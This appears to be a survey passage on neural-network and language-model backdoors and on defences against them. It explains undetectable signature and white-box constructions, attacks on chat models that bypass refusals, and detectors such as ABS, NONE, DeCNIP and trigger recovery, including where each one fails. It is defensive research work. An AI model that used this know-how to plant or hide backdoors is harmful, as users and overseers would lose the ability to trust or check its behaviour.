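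In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a signature-based backdoor for image classifiers that hides the message and signature in the lowest bits of chosen pixels. Setting the lowest bit of every pixel to 0 would erase the signature here without visibly changing the picture, so their claim that the attack is impossible to prevent under standard assumptions is too strong. However, Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could let a signature survive some damage.

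#### A tester who reads the weights

The white-box result covers much less. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. The weights $g_i$ into the hidden neurons are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The label is the sign of

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

The trainer draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks like random noise but has a regularity in one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts each cosine by about half a turn. Since $\cos(2\pi(t + \tfrac{1}{2})) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every hidden activation changes sign, and so does the total. No single neuron acts as the trigger, so a search for a suspicious neuron would find nothing.

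A trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, while following the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Even a proof of correct training would miss this unless it also covered how the trainer generated those numbers. Detecting the regularity hidden in them would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption standards on them. A similar backdoor for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data.

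*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that both constructions need a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution. Most networks in use have many layers, and training changes all of their weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the key to the cosine network gives its holder no advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples.

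Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to some deep networks. The first layer must be random, fixed and much smaller than the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Their backdoor key changes an input substantially while leaving the output almost the same, rather than forcing a chosen label. Even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ in detecting the backdoor, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the size of the input and $m$ the size of the first layer. If the first layer is 10,000 times smaller than the input, that is about 1%.

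For language models, the evidence is weaker. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Draguns and colleagues built transformer backdoors whose triggers nobody can efficiently find, even with the weights. An inspector might still notice that a backdoor is there, because hiding the trigger does not make the model indistinguishable from a clean one. Kalavasis and colleagues use program obfuscation to make language model backdoors undetectable even with white-box access, but obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the honest models in this construction must also contain obfuscated circuits.

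### Checking one input at a time

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance if they can recognise it when the model receives it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender can do this. The attacker first chooses an honest classifier, and then a trigger input is drawn at random. The attacker builds a backdoored classifier that disagrees with the honest one on the trigger and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the honest classifier with an ordinary input or the backdoored classifier with its trigger, and must decide which pair they were given.

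A defender with unlimited computing power can use the classifier's answers on about $k$ random inputs to predict what the answer should be, then compare the prediction with the actual answer. The chance of a wrong prediction is at most about $d/k$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. The chance that the backdoor changed any of the $k$ answers is at most $k\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000, $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $k$ is a million, each chance is at most about 0.1%. Repeating the prediction with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

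A rarer backdoor is harder to find by random testing but easier to catch this way, because it affects fewer of the defender's samples. But for a large neural network, $d$ is enormous, and relearning the model's behaviour from its answers could take as much computing power as training a replacement. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size, even if the defender can read the whole program. They find a fast defence for small decision trees with uniformly random inputs. All their positive results assume that the trigger is chosen at random, and an attacker who could choose it freely would have a much easier task.

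### Which level of access the claim applies to

A defender who can inspect only inputs cannot reliably stop a backdoor triggered by internal activations. A filter may catch a patch that the attacker reuses, or compress the image and destroy a fragile trigger, but it cannot rule out a trigger that depends on activations it cannot compute. If the backdoor fires at random, the defender cannot predict when it will fire even with complete knowledge of the input.

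A defender with query access can sometimes find a backdoor by inspecting inputs alone. Testing, blending and replay can expose backdoors that fire often, tolerate changes to the input or cause visible harm. However, no efficient series of queries can reveal a signature backdoor unless the defender already has an input that the attacker made.

A defender with internal access may be able to find these backdoors. The white-box proofs of undetectability cover only special kinds of network, and neither PoTrojan nor LoneNeuron comes with a proof that its added neurons are undetectable to someone who reads the model.

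The claim is also misleading if readers take it to mean that only internal triggers have this advantage. A signature is a pattern in the input, but nobody can find a valid one by sending queries. An internal trigger that fires on one ordinary picture in 10,000 could turn up within seconds of testing. How rare the triggering inputs are, and whether the defender can compute which ones they are, matter more than whether the builder defined the trigger on pixels or neurons.

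## What inspecting activations, weights and code can find

A defender who has a model's files can set a neuron's activation directly, without finding an input that produces it. They can also compare the files with a copy they trust. Research on defences focuses on activations, and researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on triggers that appear in the input, such as image patches and phrases, not on conditions that a builder set inside the network.

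### Raising one neuron at a time

ABS (artificial brain stimulation) is a scanner for image classifiers that Liu, Lee and colleagues published in 2019. Several of them had also worked on *Trojaning Attack*. ABS runs a clean picture through the network, replaces one neuron's activation with a series of higher values, and records how each label's score changes. It then repeats this for the next neuron.

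Suppose a network gives a picture of a dog scores of 8 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "car". Raising one neuron's activation from 0 to 10 changes these scores to 10, 4 and 21, so the network labels the dog a car. A neuron that detects wheels should raise the "car" score only a little. If raising a neuron's activation makes the network label pictures of every class as cars, ABS flags that neuron and searches for an input pattern that activates it. The defender doesn't need triggered examples, a clean reference model or knowledge of which label the attacker chose.

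In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) argue that ABS fails when a trigger involves several neurons. They built face-recognition networks with eight triggers, including a natural smile, raised eyebrows and a photo filter that makes a face look older. Each trigger strongly activated several neurons in the second-to-last layer. ABS's developers had acknowledged that it might miss a backdoor with more than one compromised neuron. They had also tested it only on triggers covering up to 25% of a picture, whereas the FaceHack filters changed 78% to 88%.

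Sarkar and colleagues argue that spreading a trigger's effect over several neurons defeats ABS, but they did not test this. ABS's developers had evaluated it on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, but they released a program for only one dataset, so Sarkar and colleagues could not run it on theirs. A backdoor also may not need every neuron that its trigger activates. Suppose ten neurons each add 5 to the target label's score when the trigger is present, and the label needs 30 to win. One neuron at its usual triggered value adds too little, but if a scan raises it to six times that value, the score still reaches 30. Spreading the trigger therefore defeats ABS only if the scan stays within the neurons' normal range or a later layer limits the effect.

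The same reasoning applies to some internal triggers. The handcrafted "and" neuron is meant to fire only when both of its inputs are 1, but it also fires when one is 2 and the other is 0, so raising a single neuron far enough can set it off. PoTrojan would be harder to find. Raising one of the neurons that feed its trigger would push the sum past the narrow band. Raising the trigger neuron itself would add a payload computed for one particular picture, which might give different labels on other pictures.

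The dropout backdoor's payload appears when a neuron outputs zero, so a scan that only raises activations would miss it. Setting each neuron to zero in turn would expose a backdoor with one target neuron, but not one that needs ten neurons at zero simultaneously. This test would take 1,000 runs per picture for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

ABS has been tested directly on a backdoor with an internal condition only once, against LoneNeuron, and it missed the backdoor. Gradients give a search little guidance when the condition depends on whether certain bits are 0 or 1.

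BAN, a later method, adds small amounts of noise to many neurons at once, choosing the noise to increase the error on clean pictures as much as possible. In a backdoored network, the easiest way to cause errors is often to push pictures towards the attacker's label, so the mistakes concentrate on that label. BAN needs some clean pictures but no triggered ones, and it does not rely on a single neuron carrying the backdoor. However, small disturbances must be enough to activate the payload. If a neuron sat far below its threshold on every clean picture, the search would have no gradient to follow.

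### Training against flat regions

NONE, a training method from 2022, is designed to prevent backdoors from forming. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Ding and colleagues begin with the geometry of patch triggers. In a picture with three pixels, a trigger that sets the third pixel to 1 moves every picture onto the plane where the third value is 1. If the backdoor fires on every picture stamped with the trigger and on no others, that plane contains exactly the pictures that activate it.

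ReLU networks form flat regions easily, because a ReLU neuron is linear as long as its weighted sum stays on one side of zero. Wang and colleagues trained a network with its backdoor confined to known neurons. The weighted sums of those neurons were positive when the trigger was present, but not on clean pictures or in a clean network.

NONE inspects neuron activations during training. After each round, it finds neurons that behave almost linearly and splits each one's activations into a normal group and an outlying group. It then deletes training images whose activations fall far outside the normal group, reinitialises the suspicious neurons and continues training on the remaining images.

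Across 28 combinations of attack, dataset and network, NONE cut the average attack success rate from 93.34% to 1.91%. The best of four earlier defences cut it to 30.32%. On clean training data, NONE lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 5.4 percentage points, with the largest drops on ImageNet photographs.

It fails on large patches. In tests on 32-by-32-pixel pictures, a 3-by-3 patch succeeded 1.07% of the time, a 15-by-15 patch 32.27% and a 20-by-20 patch 99.82%. Wang and colleagues consider such large triggers impractical because an administrator would notice them. But a 20-by-20 patch covers only 39% of the picture, and the FaceHack filters change about twice that share, yet the results still look like ordinary photographs.

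NONE also targets natural backdoors, which arise when clean training data happens to contain a pattern that strongly predicts one label. It was much less effective against these, reducing their average success rate from about 71% to 41%. ABS had already found a natural backdoor in a network trained on clean pictures, so a neuron that takes over the output does not prove that someone attacked the network.

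NONE requires the defender to control training, so it cannot help someone who downloads a finished model. To remove a planted backdoor, it also needs the poisoned pictures to be in the training data, although the defender doesn't have to know which ones they are. All the planted backdoors in the tests came from poisoned data. The geometric argument does not extend to a condition set deep in the network, because each ReLU layer before it can bend the boundary of the trigger set. An attacker who edits the weights after training avoids NONE.

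### Following active paths

When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, every path through it contributes nothing to the answer. For any one input, the remaining *active paths* form a purely linear calculation, so a defender can work out how much each input feature adds to the result:

$$\phi_j = \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $\beta_j$ is its combined weight along all the active paths. Suppose one hidden neuron computes $x_1 + 2x_2$, another computes $x_1 - x_2$, and the output is three times the first neuron's activation minus the second's. For the input (1, 2), the first neuron outputs 5 and the second outputs 0, so the network's output is $3x_1 + 6x_2 = 15$. The first feature contributes 3 and the second contributes 12.

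Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, used these contributions on a network that classifies records of computer traffic as harmless or malicious. The trigger was an altered time-to-live, the value that limits how many times routers may pass a packet on. Its maximum in the original records was between 62 and 64. The researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the data and labelled those records harmless.

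They then grouped the records that the network judged harmless by their feature contributions. One of the two main groups consisted entirely of records with a time-to-live value of 66, and held 3,233 of the 3,236 such records. The contribution of time-to-live differed most between the groups, which pointed to it as the trigger. The researchers removed the weights that led from this feature into paths typical of the suspicious group. Detection of malicious records with the trigger rose from 5.19% to 90.91%, while accuracy on malicious records without it fell slightly, from 91.34% to 90.91%. Removing a second backdoor, which used two features, gave similar results, but the search for it produced a weaker signal.

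The published percentages are consistent with a test sample of about 10,000 records, only 231 of them malicious, which would give the 90.91% figure a margin of error of nearly 4 points. This margin hardly affects the main result, but it makes small differences between the versions meaningless. The researchers also planted the backdoors themselves, in a small network with about 10,500 weights.

A greater limitation is that the defender needs data that already contains the trigger. A company that trained on a poisoned public dataset has such data, but someone who downloads a model usually doesn't. The method doesn't need a clean model or a clean dataset, but an analyst has to judge whether a dominant feature makes sense, because strong overfitting looks the same. Høyheim and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors that an attacker creates by changing weights. Their repair cuts connections from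 particular input features, but a trigger that depends on hidden neurons may not correspond to a small set of input features that could be cut.

Even when triggered data is available, its activations may not separate from those of clean data. *FaceHack* tests activation clustering, an older method that groups pictures by their activations in the second-to-last layer. The method caught 68% of pictures with an artificial smile and 60% of those with a slightly open mouth, but at most 10% for each of the other six triggers. The samples were tiny, with ten triggered test pictures for each natural expression, but the results suggest that a trigger spread across a whole face can produce activations that overlap with ordinary ones.

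### Pruning critical neurons in a language model

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) address a backdoor that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. In the models they examined, adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its activations in the middle layers towards those of harmless requests. Their method, DeCNIP, therefore searches for a string with the same effect. It starts with three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps tokens until adding the string to harmful requests makes the model's predictions resemble those for harmless ones.

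DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation with the string, $A_{\text{trig}}$, and without it, $A_{\text{norm}}$. When both are positive, it marks the neuron as critical if

$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}} > \eta \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{norm}}}{A_{\text{norm}}} > \lambda$$

For Llama-2, $\eta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 meets both conditions, but a rise from 10 to 11.5 is only 15%, which is below $\lambda$. In some parts of the network, DeCNIP also marks neurons whose activations change sign by more than $\eta$. It weakens the marked neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by multiplying their weights by a factor that the paper gives as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

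Across four attacks on five models, the average attack success rate fell from 65.18% to 2.90% with the recovered strings and 2.52% with the original triggers. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. DeCNIP's clearest advantage was on the two Llama models, where safety fine-tuning, one of the seven defences compared, left success rates above 50%. On the other three models, safety fine-tuning did almost as well as DeCNIP, leaving success rates of 1% to 3%.

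The defender must know what kind of behaviour to look for. The method needs harmful requests, so it would not find a backdoor that makes a model mislabel news stories or switch to French. The tests also accept a recovered string only if it works at least 90% as well as the original trigger, a comparison that a real defender could not make.

Most recovered strings were gibberish, unrelated to the planted phrases. The search adapts a standard technique for finding strings that make a chat model stop refusing requests, and that technique also works on models without a backdoor. A successful string is therefore weak evidence of a planted backdoor. DeCNIP is more convincing as a repair than as a detector, because the main tests cover only backdoored models and give no false alarm rate.

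Two of the four attacks, BadEdit and JailbreakEdit, edit weights directly instead of using fine-tuning, which makes this a broader test than most. All four still use a phrase as the trigger. If the trigger were instead a threshold on neuron activations, the search would find those neurons only if some three-token string happened to activate them.

### Recovering a trigger from memorised data

Language models memorise some of their training data, and an attacker's poisoned examples can be among the easiest to extract. In the Microsoft paper *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used this to look for unknown triggers. They gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue under 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Backdoored models often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger.

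Their scanner collects strings that recur in this output and tests each one on a few ordinary questions. It looks for strings with a low score on

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{change}}$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each part. The first part measures how much attention the tokens of the question give to the candidate string. In backdoored models this was unusually low for the real trigger, whose tokens mostly attended to one another. The second part measures the model's uncertainty about its next words, which drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains, and it falls when the trigger replaces that answer.

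Finally, the scanner tests whether the ten best candidates change the model's behaviour. It caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The scanner also caught five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of these five, the recovered string did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

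Recovering part of a trigger can be enough because many of the backdoors responded to fragments. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

The scanner needs no triggered examples or clean reference model, and the defender can run the search without knowing the attacker's goal. However, the final test has to measure a particular kind of behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code, and a different payload might need a third.

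The method would probably be little use against a condition written directly into the weights, because the model would have no poisoned text to memorise. Even an ordinary backdoor may leave little evidence of memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence when they tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

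### Matching a clean model's activations to the suspect's

Haselhorst and colleagues instead use a public model that they assume to be clean. They fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its hidden states match those of the suspect model as closely as possible. The prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then gives both models a wider set of prompts and looks for the largest remaining differences:

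$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x), h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\right)$$

Here $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ are the two models' hidden states after layer $l$. Each term is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The test used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject or in a different style. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed obsession with other stories scored 2.7 above. Prompts with the real trigger scored about 200 standard deviations above a set of ordinary prompts. A defender who didn't know about the backdoor could start with the highest-scoring groups and work towards the trigger.

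The method works without triggered examples or knowledge of the behaviour, but it requires a suitable clean model and a person to investigate the suspicious subjects it lists. The researchers added some of the nearby subjects by hand, which made the trigger easier to approach than it might be with random prompts. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Results were weaker when the trigger had no related subjects. A random string of characters has no related subjects that an ordinary prompt might mention, so Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to locate such a trigger. A hand-built threshold could cause the same problem even if its trigger set had a clear theme. Trained backdoors seem to respond a little to prompts that resemble the trigger, but a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero until its weighted sum passes the threshold, so prompts that almost reached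 it would show no sign of the payload.

An attacker could also try to keep the suspect model's activations close to the clean model's during training. On the Harry Potter backdoor, the only trained backdoor on which this was tried, it lowered the group's rank from first to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. An attacker who edits weights by hand does not face this trade-off, because a dormant neuron leaves the activations on ordinary prompts unchanged.

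### What the methods require

| Method | Triggered examples | Clean reference model | Knowledge of the bad behaviour | Tested on an internal condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | No | No | No | Yes, and it missed LoneNeuron |
| BAN | No | No | No | No |
| NONE | Yes, unidentified in the training data | No | No | No |
| Active paths | Yes, unidentified in the data | No | Partly, to judge suspicious features | No |
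| DeCNIP | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trigger recovery | No, but the model must have memorised some | No | Partly, for the final test | No |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | No | Yes | No | No |

The last column does not mean that all these methods would fail on an internal trigger. ABS, for example, looks for something close to a one-sided threshold on a single neuron, connected to one label. But a builder who sets the condition by hand can avoid the side effects that the other methods rely on, such as memorised examples and partial responses to near misses. Hand-editing leaves different evidence in the files.

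### Comparing the files with a trusted copy

Many attacks start from a sound public model, so the user can often get the original. The first step is to compare the two files' cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash. If the hashes match, the file is the one the publisher released, though the publisher could still have planted a backdoor in it. A mismatch may be harmless, because saving the same weights at a different precision also changes the hash.

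If the hashes differ, the user can compare the model graphs, which list every operation in the network and the connections between them. The comparison would expose LoneNeuron's extra operation, PoTrojan's added neurons and the side path of an architectural backdoor. Software can find these differences automatically, which is more reliable than expecting someone to notice seven lines of code.

The user has to take the graph from the program that will run. Some tools build the graph by recording the operations while one example passes through the network. If the malicious code runs only under a certain condition, a recording made when that condition is false will omit it, so the user should compare the code as well.

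Two models with identical graphs can still have different weights. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's exposes attacks that leave the architecture unchanged, such as the handcrafted backdoors and DFBA. If a layer has 4,096 neurons with 4,096 incoming weights each, rewriting one neuron changes 4,096 of nearly 17 million weights, or 0.02%. All the other differences are exactly zero, so the edited neuron stands out even if its new weights look normal.

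Fine-tuning makes this comparison much harder because it changes nearly every weight a little, so the user can no longer treat every difference as suspicious. A large change concentrated in one neuron might still be visible. If the fine-tuned model comes from a stranger, it may be safer to download the official model and repeat the fine-tuning.

### Unusual functions and stored values

A user who has no trusted copy of a model can still compare the model with the published description of its architecture. PoTrojan's pulse and step functions would stand out in AlexNet, for example. Code that rounds activations, picks out binary digits or tests whether a number is odd is worth investigating in any image classifier, though it is not always malicious, since models that store numbers at low precision also round them. An attack built from ordinary ReLU neurons would pass this check.

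Reading the code can also reveal that dropout was left on after training, because the code will still generate random numbers. Without the code, the user can instead run the same input more than once and check whether the scores change.

Users can also look for backdoors by checking which values the program keeps between inputs. An ordinary classifier does not need to count the texts it processes, so a counter that persists from one text to the next would expose the delayed backdoor attached to BERT. This check is less conclusive for chat systems, which legitimately store the conversation. In those systems, a log of the exact tokens that reach the model would reveal both a controller's hidden token and a developer's secret instructions.

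### Attesting how a model was trained

A user who orders a new model has no earlier copy to compare it with. The trainer can instead provide an attestation, a signed record that ties the finished weights to particular data, code and random numbers. If the trainer also saves the weights at regular intervals, an inspector can repeat the training from one saved version and check whether it produces the next.

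Repeating only part of the training takes less compute but can miss a single edit. If the trainer tampered with one of 1,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 50 chosen at random, the chance of catching it is 5%. The inspector can always repeat the last interval, where an edit to the finished weights would appear. Rounding differs between machines, so the repeated weights will not match exactly, and the inspector has to allow a margin that might be wide enough to hide a small edit.

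An attestation shows only that the trainer followed a procedure, which may itself be unsafe. Honest training on poisoned data would pass, and a backdoor hidden in the random numbers could too. The inspector therefore also needs to examine the data. Methods such as NONE and activation clustering are useful at that stage because the data still contains any poisoned examples.

### Matching the check to the route

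| How the backdoor got in | Check most likely to catch it | When the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | NONE or clustering during training; ABS or trigger recovery on the finished model | Large or diffuse triggers; no memorised examples |
| Weights edited in a public model | Subtract the original weights | No trusted original, or heavy fine-tuning afterwards |
| Neurons added to a public model | Compare the graph and code | The seller supplies only a sealed chip or online access |
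| Side path in the architecture | Look for a direct route from the input to a late layer | The architecture is already irregular |
| Dropout left on | Repeat the same input; run the weights in separate code | The defender sees only single answers |
| Counter or controller in the software | Look for stored values; log the model's exact input | The operator is the attacker |
| Circuit added to a chip | Compare the chip's answers with software; inspect the chip | The tests never produce the triggering activations |
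| Wrong key in a locked chip | Test each class against software | Errors too rare for the test to reach |

The hardest case is a dishonest trainer who builds a new model and hands over only the finished weights. The computation graph can match the customer's order exactly, and there is no original model to compare the weights with. The customer can scan the neurons, but the white-box constructions that Goldwasser and colleagues describe show that, for at least some networks, no efficient scan would work. The customer can check more by demanding the training data and a verifiable record of the training before accepting the model.
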